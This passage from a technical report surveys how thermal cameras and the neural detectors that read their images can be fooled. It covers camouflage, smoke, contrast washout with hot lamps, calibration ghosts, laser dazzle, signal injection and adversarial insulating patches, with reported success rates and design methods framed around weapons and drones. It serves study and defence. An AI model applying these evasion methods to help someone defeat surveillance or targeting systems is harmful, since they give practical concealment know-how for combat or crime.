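*AMC-SWMO Countermeasures Study* gives a neat demonstration that a correct average temperature does not hide an object. Its example is a small experimental aircraft, the Long-EZ, seen from behind by a long-wave camera. The engine and propeller looked hot while the cowling and wingtips looked cold, so the average differed from the background by only 0.026 K. The study then altered the background in the picture to make it uniform and exactly equal to the aircraft's average. The aircraft was still plainly visible. The study proposes a better measure:

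effective contrast = √(ΔT² + σ²)

ΔT is the difference between the average temperatures of the target and its background, and σ is the spread of temperatures across the target. Even with ΔT at zero, the aircraft had an effective contrast of 0.206 K, which predicted near-certain detection by the camera in question. Camouflage has to match the background part by part to defeat a sensor that forms an image, though matching the average may be enough against an old seeker that detects only a point.

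Partial concealment can still spoil a shot. An imaging munition may set its aim point by a vehicle's hot spots and outline, so masking the hottest part shifts the aim, perhaps towards an edge. A single hot spot seen from afar can also separate into several as the munition approaches.

The background's temperature also changes. The review *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024) says that traditional thermal camouflage works only at specific background temperatures, so researchers want adjustable surfaces. US Army Materiel Command considered the infrared benefit of nets and foliage generally overstated. Depending on the weather and the material, their effect ranged from hiding a vehicle very well to making it easier to detect.

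### Thermal crossover

An object can fade from a thermal image without camouflage when it looks as warm as its background, which is called thermal crossover. A steel bridge, for example, heats up quickly in the morning sun and cools quickly after dusk, while the river below hardly changes temperature. The bridge is warmer than the water by day and colder late at night, so twice a day the two look equally warm and the bridge fades from the image.

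In *Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR*, Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2009) measured when two parked military vehicles in New Jersey lost thermal contrast with their surroundings. A long-wave infrared camera on a tower half a kilometre away took images every ten minutes for three days in May. On the second day, one vehicle lost its contrast with the grass at about 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and with the trees behind it at 08:00 and 21:00. A vehicle hidden against one background may therefore still be visible against another a few metres away. Felton and colleagues report that the loss of contrast lasted up to two hours at a time. Light rain also reduced contrast, because wet surfaces all looked about equally warm.

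These contrasts are differences between averages, so by the same argument as for the Long-EZ, some of the vehicle's features may have stayed visible. The experiment also tested a camera that measures polarisation. Smooth artificial surfaces tend to polarise infrared radiation more than grass and leaves do, and the camera could usually distinguish at least part of a vehicle during crossover. Clouds reduced this advantage, as did a truck parked about 5 metres from one vehicle, because both added reflected radiation.

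A living person does not cool down at night as a parked vehicle does, so crossover, when a person and the background look equally warm, depends mainly on how hot the surroundings get. Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Understanding Infrared Energy and the Effects of Solar Loading* shows a firefighter at midday who nearly disappears against a sun-warmed brick wall. Automatic intruder detectors have trouble in the same conditions. Arlowe and Dykhuizen's *Environmental Sensitivity of Thermal Intrusion Detection* reports, from work at Sandia National Laboratories, that solar heating can exceed a person's thermal radiation a hundredfold. Changing backgrounds also cause false alarms, and Peck's *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes* uses a field experiment to work out when these are likely.

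### Thermal cloaks in Ukraine

Most recent field evidence on camouflage for people comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones with thermal cameras hunt individual soldiers. This evidence consists of videos and soldiers' accounts, not trials. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless—and troops keep sticking their heads out* (2025), drawing on The Telegraph, describes Russian cloaks that showed up as cold spots on warmer ground and left heads and limbs uncovered. The same outlet's *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* explains that a foil blanket appears as a dark square on ground warmer than its outer face and as a white square on cooler ground. In *Russia’s cloaks of invisibility fail to fool Ukrainian drones on front lines* (2025), Denys Bobkov, a Ukrainian brigade spokesman, said that soldiers became easier targets because they trusted their cloaks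 too much.

In a case from January 2026, however, a man in a thermal poncho was barely visible to an attacking drone's thermal camera as he crossed open snow. The drone killed him anyway. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin*, which is based on the footage, suggests that the crew may have found him with a daylight camera. It adds that drone crews also follow footprints, because compacted snow looks warmer than loose snow. The article also says that such ponchos can trap almost all of the wearer's body heat, but for the reasons above they cannot do so for long.

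These reports show that the cloaks can fail in the ways physics predicts, but they don't establish a failure rate, because Ukrainian units publish videos of successful attacks, which leave out the soldiers drones didn't notice.

### Smoke and the transmission law

An obscurant lowers T, the fraction of the target's radiation that gets through to the sensor. Each layer of a cloud removes the same fraction of what reaches it, so T follows an exponential law:

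T = exp(−optical depth)

A cloud with an optical depth of 0.3 lets 74 per cent of the infrared radiation through, and one with an optical depth of 3 lets 5 per cent through. Two clouds of depth 3, one behind the other, let through 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent.

For smoke, the optical depth is the mass of smoke along the line of sight, in grams per square metre, multiplied by an extinction coefficient for the wavelength. A thin, dense cloud therefore hides as much as a deep, sparse one of equal mass. US Army Materiel Command lists nominal coefficients for several smokes. Fog oil, an ordinary screening smoke, has 6.85 square metres per gram in visible light and 0.02 in the long-wave infrared. The multispectral smoke in the list, designed to block infrared as well, has between 1 and 2 in every band. With 2 grams per square metre in the way, these values let through:

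| Band | Fog oil | Multispectral smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | under 0.001% | 2–14% |
| Short-wave (1.06 micrometres) | 0.1% | 2–14% |
| Mid-wave (3–5 micrometres) | 61% | 2–14% |
| Long-wave (8–12 micrometres) | 96% | 2–14% |

The same bank of fog oil is a white wall to the eye and almost clear air to a long-wave camera. Its droplets are small compared with long-wave radiation, which passes them with little scattering. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which reconstructs scenes behind smoke from thermal images, relies on the same property in smoke from fires. It notes an exception close to the flames, where the smoke is hot enough to show up itself. (Radar passes through both smokes in the table almost unweakened, one reason to combine it with infrared.)

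A smoke cloud of optical depth 3 lets through about 5 per cent of the infrared radiation from a target, which may be enough for a sensitive camera. A person 15 °C warmer than the background would appear 0.75 °C warmer through the cloud, and good thermal cameras detect differences of 0.05 °C. In practice the cloud adds radiation of its own, which varies from place to place and can hide a faint target. But smoke drifts, thins and develops holes.

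### Fog

Meteorologists define visibility by the same law. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 per cent of its initial intensity, an optical depth of 3. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, applies the 5 per cent limit to contrast and classifies a visibility of 165 metres as light fog and 50 metres as dense fog.

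Whether infrared gets further than visible light depends on the size of the particles in the air. In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions*, Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson (2019) observed targets outdoors at 0.5, 1 and 2 kilometres. Longer wavelengths got through haze and fine fog better, but wavelength made little difference in rain, snow and dense fog, where the particles are large. Thin cirrus can be nearly transparent to the eye but nearly opaque to infrared at 8 to 13 micrometres, according to *StarDICE IV* (2025), a paper on correcting telescope measurements for cloud.

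Beier and Gemperlein (2004), in *Simulation of infrared detection range at fog conditions for Enhanced Vision Systems*, modelled how far infrared cameras can see through fog during aircraft landings. The camera maker FLIR summarises their results in *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?*. At a visibility of 1,220 metres, both mid-wave and long-wave cameras saw much further than the eye. At 610 metres, only the long-wave camera did, seeing about four times as far. At 305 metres and below, thermal cameras had virtually no advantage over the eye.

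Rivera Velázquez and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a 30-metre fog chamber, cameras with narrow fields of view kept most of their contrast on plates heated to 40–60 °C until visibility fell to about 15 metres. But the plates stood only 10 to 25 metres away, about 0.7 to 1.7 times that visibility, so the cameras did not see much further than an eye would have. The team also included employees of AdaSky, which made the cameras. In independent outdoor measurements by Felton and colleagues in New Jersey, all contrast disappeared for over two hours when thick fog settled over the vehicles, half a kilometre from the camera.

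Fog also made an object easier to see in the chamber. The 30 °C plate was close to room temperature and hard to pick out in clear air. Moderate fog covered the room with a warmer-looking haze, and the plate stood out against it as a cooler shape.

### Glass, plastic and leaves

Ordinary glass is clear to the eye but opaque to long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera pointed at a window measures the temperature of the pane, not the person behind it. *Depth thermography* (2019) uses this property in fused silica, a pure form of glass. Its camera measured the surface temperature of the hot glass at 7.5 to 13 micrometres. Thin plastic can hide an object from the eye but let long-wave infrared through. In *Visible to Longwave-infrared imaging via an inverse-designed monolithic lens* (2025), a gloved hand under a white plastic sheet, and then under camouflage fabric, was invisible in photographs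 but clear in long-wave images.

Leaves contain a lot of water and block long-wave radiation. They stay near the air temperature, partly because evaporation cools them, so a dense canopy hides what is beneath it and does not stand out. However, radiation in every band passes through the gaps between leaves, and a moving drone looks through many of these gaps in turn. Cut branches dry out, lose their cooling and begin to look different from the living plants around them. In the mid-wave band, sunlight also affects how warm leaves look. *Diurnal Variation of Desert Midwave Infrared Images*, by Constantikes, Thomas and Claussen, reports that foliage in images of an American desert reflected enough sunlight to look warmer than the air.

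### When the target disappears

Concealment often begins after a weapon has found its target, when a man walks behind a wall or a vehicle releases smoke. A typical tracker then uses the target's last known course to predict where it should reappear. It waits for a set time, searches around the predicted position, and resumes tracking if it finds something similar enough. If it finds nothing, it drops the track and the weapon must detect the target again, which most heat-seeking missiles cannot do.

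The search area grows quickly. Suppose the turret from the first chapter is following a man 500 metres away who walks across its view at 1.5 metres per second and spends 4 seconds behind smoke. The tracker predicts a position 6 metres further on. But he may have turned back at the same pace or started running at 5 metres per second, so he could be anywhere from 6 metres behind the point where he vanished to 20 metres beyond it. Each pixel in the turret's camera covers 10 centimetres at one kilometre, or 5 centimetres at 500 metres, so this 26-metre strip is 520 pixels wide.

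Any warm object in the strip is now a possible target. The tracker can compare size, brightness and movement with what it stored earlier, but thinning smoke alters the brightness and may hide half the outline. The tracker therefore loses the real target if it requires a close match, but a looser match lets it accept another person, an animal or a sun-warmed rock. Waiting longer gives the target more time to reappear but also lets in more wrong objects. According to US Army Materiel Command, a seeker may also lock onto the edge of a hot smoke cloud and follow that instead.

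Following the wrong object is more dangerous than losing the right one if the software keeps the old label. The turret may classify the first man as an armed intruder with good reason, then apply that label to a farmer who happens to be near the first man's predicted position. A drone that has lost its radio link poses the same problem, because the pilot can no longer see that the tracker has switched targets.

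## How can a thermal camera be made to produce a false picture?

Camouflage and smoke change the radiation before it reaches the camera. The camera turns that radiation into a picture in several steps, each of which can introduce an error. Recognition software works on the finished picture, so even an excellent classifier will be wrong if a person has faded from the picture or a false figure has appeared in it.

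### From lens to picture

Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so thermal cameras have lenses of germanium or similar materials. Most long-wave cameras detect the radiation with an array of microbolometers, tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as incoming radiation warms them slightly. A microbolometer takes a moment to warm up and cool down, so a fast-moving object leaves a faint trail in the image. Mid-wave cameras typically use cooled detectors instead of microbolometers.

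A thermal camera's raw signal is uneven because its pixels differ slightly from one another and drift as the camera's own temperature changes. The camera recalibrates every few minutes, giving each pixel a correction. Some cameras briefly interrupt the picture by closing a shutter, then measure its uniform surface and cancel any differences between pixels. Others keep filming and estimate the corrections from the scene.

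After calibration, each pixel typically holds a 14-bit or 16-bit number. A 14-bit number can take 16,384 values, but the picture that goes to the screen and the software usually has only 256 grey levels. Different raw values therefore have to share a grey level, and most cameras recalculate the grouping for every frame. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, traced the flaws in nine public sets of infrared drone images to the steps that caused them. They note that this conversion generally can't be reversed without the range and formula the camera used, which the datasets typically omit. According to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), the conversion also leaves comb-like gaps in the distribution of grey levels. Some cameras then sharpen edges or add colours, and the recorder may compress the video and print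 the time or a crosshair over it.

A neural network trained on images from one set of cameras may later have to work with a camera that processes images differently, which is another case of distribution shift. Lenhard and colleagues trained detectors on three of the nine datasets and found that the choice of training images mattered more than the version or size of the network. The best combination of training images and network still missed more than 40 per cent of the drones, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. It performed worst with very small drones, cluttered urban backgrounds and thermal crossover.

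### How a hot object hides a person

The simplest way to assign grey levels is to make the coldest point black and the hottest white, and to space everything else evenly between them:

grey levels between two objects = 256 × temperature difference / temperature span of the scene

Suppose the turret from the first chapter watches a scene that ranges from 15 to 35 °C, and a person in it is 5 degrees warmer than the surroundings. The span is 20 degrees, so the person stands out by 256 × 5/20 = 64 grey levels. If someone now puts a heater at 195 °C into the scene, the span grows to 180 degrees and the person stands out by only 256 × 5/180, or about 7 levels. The person is as warm as before and sends the camera as much radiation as before, but has nearly vanished from the picture. (Because radiation rises faster than temperature, only about 4 levels would remain at a wavelength of 10 micrometres.)

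Many cameras avoid this problem by using histogram equalization instead. The camera counts how many pixels have each raw value and gives more grey levels to the ranges that contain many pixels, so a few very hot pixels cannot take up most of the scale. Plateau equalization, a version common in car cameras, also limits how many levels are given to a large uniform area such as the sky.

In some scenes this protection fails. In *The Heat is On*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues report that plateau equalization can fall back to something close to even spacing. At one typical setting, between 19 and 61 per cent of the images in three public thermal datasets met their criterion for this, with no attacker involved. They then put a small, very hot lamp in front of a camera and found that a pedestrian's brightness in the picture fell by up to 91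 per cent when the lamp was close and by 50 per cent when it was 20 metres away. The brightness fell equally wherever the pedestrian stood, as expected if the camera rescales the whole picture at once.

### Tests on three cameras

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three commercial thermal cameras, the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130. They fed the pictures to three widely used object-detection networks, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, which they had further trained on thermal images of roads. They also tested two networks that combine thermal and daylight pictures. Besides the weakness in contrast adjustment, they found one in calibration and one in the lens.

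The calibration weakness affects cameras that recalibrate without a shutter. Such a camera relies on the scene changing all the time, so it treats a signal that stays on the same pixel as a fault of that pixel. It keeps a running average:

new estimate = w × latest reading + (1 − w) × old estimate

If w is 0.2, a hot object that stays in place for ten updates accounts for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, of the estimate. The camera then subtracts some of the object's heat as if it were a fault. After the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting until the next calibration, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. Sunlight or a hot exhaust pipe can cause such a patch by accident. The team produced patches shaped like people, and the detectors reported nonexistent pedestrians, in some cases minutes after the heat source had gone. At night a real pedestrian usually looks brighter than the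 background, but these patches were darker, so the detectors probably relied more on outline than on warmth. The most effective figure was in mid-stride, with its arms and legs clearly visible.

The lens weakness arises because strong light bounces between the surfaces of a lens and forms a second, fainter image on the opposite side of the picture's centre. In an ordinary camera, this ghost usually takes the polygonal shape of the aperture. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* reports that such flare can change a detector's output. In the thermal camera, the ghost kept the outline of the heat source, so a person-shaped source produced a person-shaped ghost.

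The team tested all three weaknesses on moving vehicles:

| Weakness | Error | Vehicle | How often the error occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast adjustment | Missed pedestrian | Car at 40 km/h | 100%, 93–100% and 43–78%, depending on the camera |
| Calibration | False pedestrian | Car at 40 km/h | At least 91%, 83% and 55%, depending on the camera |
| Lens reflection | False pedestrian | Small robot vehicle at 2.5 km/h | 24–76%, depending on the detector |

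Driving did not remove the calibration patch, because the camera stores the faulty correction. A ghost depends on the exact angle between lamp and lens, so movement soon spoils it. With a stationary camera, ghosts fooled the detectors in 61 to 100 per cent of images.

The least affected camera uses its maker's own contrast-adjustment method, which may explain why it did better. In the pedestrian-crossing tests with one of the other two cameras, the team chose a setting that caused the even spacing, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. Those results show how bad the error is when it occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur on an ordinary road.

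The same is true of the study's best-known figure, a 50 per cent loss in pedestrian detection, which comes from a computer experiment. The team pasted recordings of the lamp into a standard set of thermal road images, applied even spacing to all of them and calculated the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The paper gives the loss as up to 50 per cent for pedestrians, and 45 per cent for the networks that also used daylight pictures. Its detailed results look worse, since the scores of the three thermal detectors fell from 0.35, 0.30 and 0.73 to below 0.1. The two detectors with the lowest starting scores were poor at finding pedestrians in these images even without the lamp.

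A different contrast method would not solve the problem. The team simulated two alternatives, and the detectors still missed between 66 and 87 per cent of pedestrians. One alternative adjusts each region of the picture separately, which limits the damage to the area around the heat source, but an attacker can place the source near the person they want to hide. The detectors missed a smaller share of cars under both methods, partly because they were better at finding cars in the first place.

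### Repairing the picture

Sara Rampazzi, whose group led the work, said in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* that "everything that we discovered is internal to the sensor." The repair therefore belongs in the camera's own software, which normally only the manufacturer can change. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence for each weakness.

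The defence for contrast adjustment is a camera that detects a sudden spike of very hot pixels and ignores it when assigning grey levels. In the turret example, the heater would appear white, and the full range of greys would again cover the other 20 degrees. This defence reduced the 50 per cent loss to 4 per cent. In outdoor pictures of a pedestrian next to the lamp, one detector again found the pedestrian in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. The defence also changed little in 565 road images that contained only natural heat sources such as sunlight.

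To prevent false patches, the camera stops updating a pixel's correction when that correction has risen without a break for too long. This could disturb the picture of a real person who stands still, so the team had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes. Because people always move slightly, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total. To remove ghosts, the camera finds very hot areas and darkens the point opposite each one. Both defences removed all the false pedestrians in the team's tests.

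The paper describes no test against an opponent who knew about the defences and adapted to them. The defences also rely on some assumptions that suit cars better than weapons. A car can ignore the hottest pixels because it needs to detect pedestrians, but a weapon may need to detect hot engines. If the camera darkens the point opposite a fire, it may also darken a real person standing there.

*Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) addresses the contrast step for a different purpose, finding faults in buildings. It cites methods that adapt the grey scale to the local scene or to the software's task. Its own method subtracts an estimate of the local background so that small warm and cold spots both remain distinguishable.

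It is uncertain how far the results apply to weapons, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues worked with road scenes and tested no weapons. Their lamp was about 10 centimetres wide and mostly stood within 5 metres of the camera. At 1 kilometre, it would cover a single pixel of the turret's camera. A burning vehicle is far larger and could accidentally wash out a weapon's picture, though the team did not test this. The calibration weakness probably matters less for a fixed turret than for a drone, because stationary surveillance cameras more often use a shutter. The team informed the manufacturers but had received no reply when the paper went to press. Rampazzi did not expect one, because the companies tend to be secretive about their technology.

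### Dazzling and damage

A laser can overwhelm a camera directly. Ritt (2023), in *Laser Safety*, distinguishes dazzle, which ends when the light stops, from permanent damage. Ritt measures dazzle by the width of the blinded spot as a fraction of the picture's longer side. The spot can be much larger than the laser's image because the lens scatters light across the sensor.

Dazzling a camera takes much less light than damaging it. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras typically withstand a million to a billion times the light that saturates them. Ritt calculates that a camera can be safe close to a laser but at risk of damage further away, because a beam that has spread to fill the lens comes to a smaller, more intense focus.

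Ritt developed these calculations for visible light and cannot confirm that they hold in the mid-wave and long-wave infrared. However, *Estimation of Lens Stray Light* lists thermal cameras among the systems that lasers can dazzle or damage, and *In-band low-power laser dazzle and pixel damage* (2018) examines both effects on an uncooled long-wave camera. A filter that excludes the laser's wavelength, like the one in the first chapter's example, may not protect a camera completely. *non linear laser dazzling an off band filtered mid infrared image* (2024) reports an experiment in which a laser dazzled a mid-wave camera through filters that should have excluded it, a result its summary calls counterintuitive.

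Dazzle can cause false targets as well as missed ones. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test with a real stop sign and a laser shining into a daylight camera from just below it. The detector had been almost certain of the sign, but with the laser on, it missed it and labelled a building as a train. The researchers then switched on high-dynamic-range imaging, which keeps detail in very bright and very dark areas. The detector found the sign again, with a score of 0.99, but still reported the train, with a score of 0.97. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* uses simulations and an optical experiment to design dazzle that misleads a classifier. For missile seekers, which laser jammers already target, *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template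 matching algorithms* (Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal, 2023) reports that dazzle that changes over time disrupts software that follows a target by comparing images.

Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, propose a protective optical element that spreads laser light out before it reaches the sensor. A neural network then cleans up the blurred picture. They designed the system for visible lasers up to a million times brighter than the level that saturates the sensor. Where the picture is still saturated, the network fills in a plausible guess, so a weapon could miss a real target if the network replaced it with background.

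### Interference in the wiring

The wires between an image sensor and its processor can act as antennas, so a radio transmitter can alter the picture without any light entering the lens. The transmitter does not need a clear view of the camera, since radio waves pass through many obstacles. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures from an ordinary camera with noisy dots and coloured stripes, which appear when whole rows of pixels are lost. In earlier experiments it cites, such interference sometimes cut the performance of vision software by more than half. Cameras that met the standards for electromagnetic compatibility were still vulnerable, because those standards deal with accidental interference. Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite a similar experiment on a thermal sensor.

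Zhang and colleagues use pixels that many sensors already have to detect the interference. These pixels lie under an opaque cover and give the camera a reference level for darkness. Nothing in the scene can make them brighter, so a sudden rise in their readings suggests interference. An attacker who alters many rows of the picture has to escape detection in every row. If the chance of escaping is 90 per cent per row and the rows are independent, the chance over 20 rows is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent.

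At best, the detector missed 2.7 per cent of attacked pictures and raised a false alarm on 2.7 per cent of clean ones. At 30 pictures a second, that is almost one false alarm per second, so a practical system would have to wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before raising an alarm. The team tested visible-light cameras in a laboratory, with the antenna at most 20 centimetres away, so the experiment does not show that the attack works at battlefield distances.

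Microwave weapons use far more power and can disrupt or destroy electronics. David Stoudt, an executive at the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, writes in Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat* that the energy can enter through an antenna, seams or unshielded wires. The effects often continue after the beam has stopped, which is why drones fall when the beam hits them. Stoudt argues that designers should build in protection from the start, because adding it later costs more and often fails. As president of a professional society for directed energy, Stoudt has a stake in the subject, but the advice is consistent with the finding that ordinary shielding does not stop deliberate interference.

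### Light that people cannot see

The silicon sensors in daylight cameras also register near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. A filter can block it, but many car makers leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens the picture in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. This lets an attacker project a pattern onto an object that the camera registers and passers-by cannot see. (A long-wave thermal camera would not register it, so on the turret only the daylight camera would be at risk.)

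In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected computed patterns onto traffic signs and drove past them with a camera. In some tests the software missed the sign, and in others it mistook the sign for a particular different one, such as a stop sign for a speed limit. At 10 and 30 km/h, the intended error occurred in 80 to 99 per cent of the video frames, depending on the type of error. For safety reasons, the team did not test higher speeds.

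Sunlight weakens the effect by drowning out the projected light. In simulations with German signs, the patterns caused the misreading the attacker chose in 76 to almost 100 per cent of cases in near darkness, but in only 1 to 10 per cent at 5,000 lux, which is well below full daylight. A weapon that uses a daylight camera would therefore be most vulnerable at dusk or indoors, where a near-infrared filter would also reduce its sensitivity most.

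Existing defences, which smoothed the picture or trained the network on examples of the attack, only reduced the attack's success rate from 95 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues developed a detection method that divides the image of the sign into regions, and this reduced the rate to 25 per cent. At its best, the method had an F1 score of 99 per cent, which means it caught most attacks and raised few false alarms. They designed it for traffic signs, but a weapon has to recognise people and vehicles, which vary much more in shape and colour.

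## How are neural networks that read infrared images deceived?

An adversarial patch makes the network misinterpret an accurate image, whereas the false pedestrians in the previous chapter came from errors inside the camera. Most of the infrared research discussed here is about hiding pedestrians from the kind of detector that cars and security cameras use, so its relevance to weapons is largely inferred.

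### From picture to boxes

A detector network proposes many rectangular boxes that might contain objects. Each box has a position, an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, merges those that overlap heavily and reports the rest.

Detectors reach these scores in different ways. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, computes them in a single pass over the picture. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions likely to contain an object and then scores each one. DETR uses a transformer, which compares every part of the picture with every other part.

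A person disappears from the network's output once every box around them scores below the detection threshold, so an attack doesn't have to make the network mistake the person for something else. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which lowering the objectness score, the network's estimate of whether a box contains an object, was more effective than forcing a wrong label. The leading infrared patches work by lowering this score.

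### Searching for a pattern

A pattern that works in one photograph is of little use, because people turn, walk and bend. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, therefore searched for a pattern that works on average. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the pattern δ that minimises

(1/N) × Σᵢ E_t[ s(xᵢ, δ, t) ] + λ × R(δ)

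N is the number of people in the training pictures, xᵢ is the picture of person i, and t is one random change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation or a different size, brightness or contrast. The score s is the detector's highest objectness score for that person with the pattern applied under those conditions. E_t is the average over all such changes, and Σᵢ divided by N is the average over people. R measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search penalises it.

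The search starts with a random pattern and improves it step by step. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's internal numbers and can calculate which small change lowers the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the scores, tries many variants and keeps the best.

The wearer of a pattern with a low average detection score may still be detected from some directions. For example, one pattern might score 0.1 from the front and 0.8 from the side, while another scores 0.47 from both. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the first pattern hides the wearer only from the front, although its average of 0.45 is lower than that of the second, which hides the wearer from both directions.

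### Why heat patterns are coarse

The designer of an infrared patch has far fewer choices than the designer of a visible-light patch, who can print any colour on each of a poster's millions of dots. A thermal image has only shades of grey, heat spreads through cloth and blurs sharp edges, and thermal cameras have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. A piece of insulation or a cooling pad has roughly one temperature throughout, so the designer can choose little more than its shape and position.

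Zhu and colleagues first ignored these limits and let the search set every pixel. This produced a fine grey speckle that cut YOLOv3's average precision (the detection score from the previous chapter) by 75 per cent in computer tests. They could not reproduce the speckle with heat, so they restricted the search to overlapping round spots, which is how small light bulbs look to a thermal camera. This left about a thousandth as many numbers to adjust, and the best pattern they chose to build cut average precision by 64 per cent in the same tests. The roughness term R also steers the search away from speckle.

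### From light bulbs to clothing

The group then built the bulb pattern on a cardboard panel held in front of the body. They describe this as the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. Several people walked the same path three times, once with the bulbs, once with a blank panel and once with nothing. The 20 videos covered indoor and outdoor scenes at distances of 3 to 15 metres. Average precision fell by 34 per cent with the bulbs and by 15 per cent with the blank panel, so the panel alone accounted for more than two fifths of the effect.

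A glowing panel is conspicuous and needs batteries. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) replaced it with insulating material on a garment, in a pattern resembling a QR code, which hid the wearer from several angles. Making the garment took seven people 15 days.

Later designers looked for simpler materials. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used warming and cooling pads that can be worn under a coat and look like plain light or dark blocks to a thermal camera. They searched only for the best size, shape and position of the blocks. They then tested YOLOv5 on 112 images taken within 4 metres. It missed the wearer more than 90 per cent of the time at 1 and 2 metres, but only about 34 per cent of the time further away, where the low-resolution camera distorted the shapes.

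Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, computed the shape and position of an insulating patch for a particular person. YOLOv3 missed a pedestrian wearing the patch in 95 per cent of about 200 video frames when the pedestrian stood indoors, facing the camera at 4 metres. The often-quoted success rate of over 90 per cent comes from this condition. The rate fell to 77 per cent when the camera moved back to 6 metres or the pedestrian sat down, and to 88 per cent outdoors.

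In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) put warming and cooling pads on the front, side and back of a pedestrian's clothing. They tested seven angles at each of four distances, from 3.8 to 8.6 metres. The success rates ranged from 41 to 100 per cent and did not rise or fall steadily with distance. At one angle, the rate was 41 per cent at 5.4 metres and 92 per cent at 7 metres. Such jumps suggest that the samples were small or that posture strongly affected the results.

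*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) describes a patch meant to work on anyone without being recomputed. It uses cooling pads with smooth, curved outlines in one fixed layout. Hu, Guo and colleagues call it the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, although the 2021 bulb pattern already came from a search that averaged over many people. In outdoor trials at 4.8 to 8.4 metres, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 93 per cent of cases overall, with a miss rate of 100 per cent up to 6 metres and 85 per cent at the longest distance.

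The paper's summary mentions five datasets and nine detectors alongside the 93 per cent figure, but the tests with those datasets and detectors took place entirely on a computer. The team computed a separate pattern for each combination of detector and dataset, and the average success rates for the five datasets ranged from 53 to 78 per cent. The physical trials used one detector and 232 images.

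In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues put insulating squares inside an ordinary-looking coat. They computed the layout on a three-dimensional model of a person so that the pattern would work from all sides. Eight volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera, wearing the computed coat, a coat with randomly placed squares or ordinary clothes. Indoors, YOLOv9 missed the wearers of the computed coat in 80 per cent of images, against 27 per cent for random squares and 7 per cent for ordinary clothes. The outdoor figures were 77, 23 and 8 per cent. Crossed arms covered part of the pattern, which reduced the effect by about 20 percentage points.

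In *AdvDyn* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, described a patch that can change its pattern. The patch is an array of small elements whose emissivity changes with voltage, like the laboratory surface in the chapter on concealment. They made it switchable because they had found that how well a fixed pattern works depends on its surroundings. A foil version of their general pattern hid people from YOLOv5 in 94 per cent of cases indoors and 82 per cent in front of vegetation, but only 53 per cent in a city. A pattern computed for vegetation reached 91 per cent there and 31 per cent in the city. Even with the right pattern for each setting, the switchable array did less well than foil, at 82 per cent in front of vegetation and 56 per cent in the city.

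| Design | Physical trial | Result with the computed pattern | Result with an uncomputed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbs, Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Several people, 20 videos, 3–15 m | Average precision down 34% | Down 15% (blank board) |
| Hot and cold blocks, Wei and colleagues, 2022 | 112 images, up to 4 m | Over 90% missed at 1–2 m, about 34% further away | None reported |
| Insulating patch, Wei and colleagues, 2023 | About 200 frames per condition, 4–6 m | 77–95% missed | None reported |
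| Blocks for several angles, Hu and colleagues, 2023 | 28 combinations of angle and distance, 3.8–8.6 m | 41–100% missed | None reported |
| Universal patch, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 232 images, 4.8–8.4 m | 93% missed | None reported |
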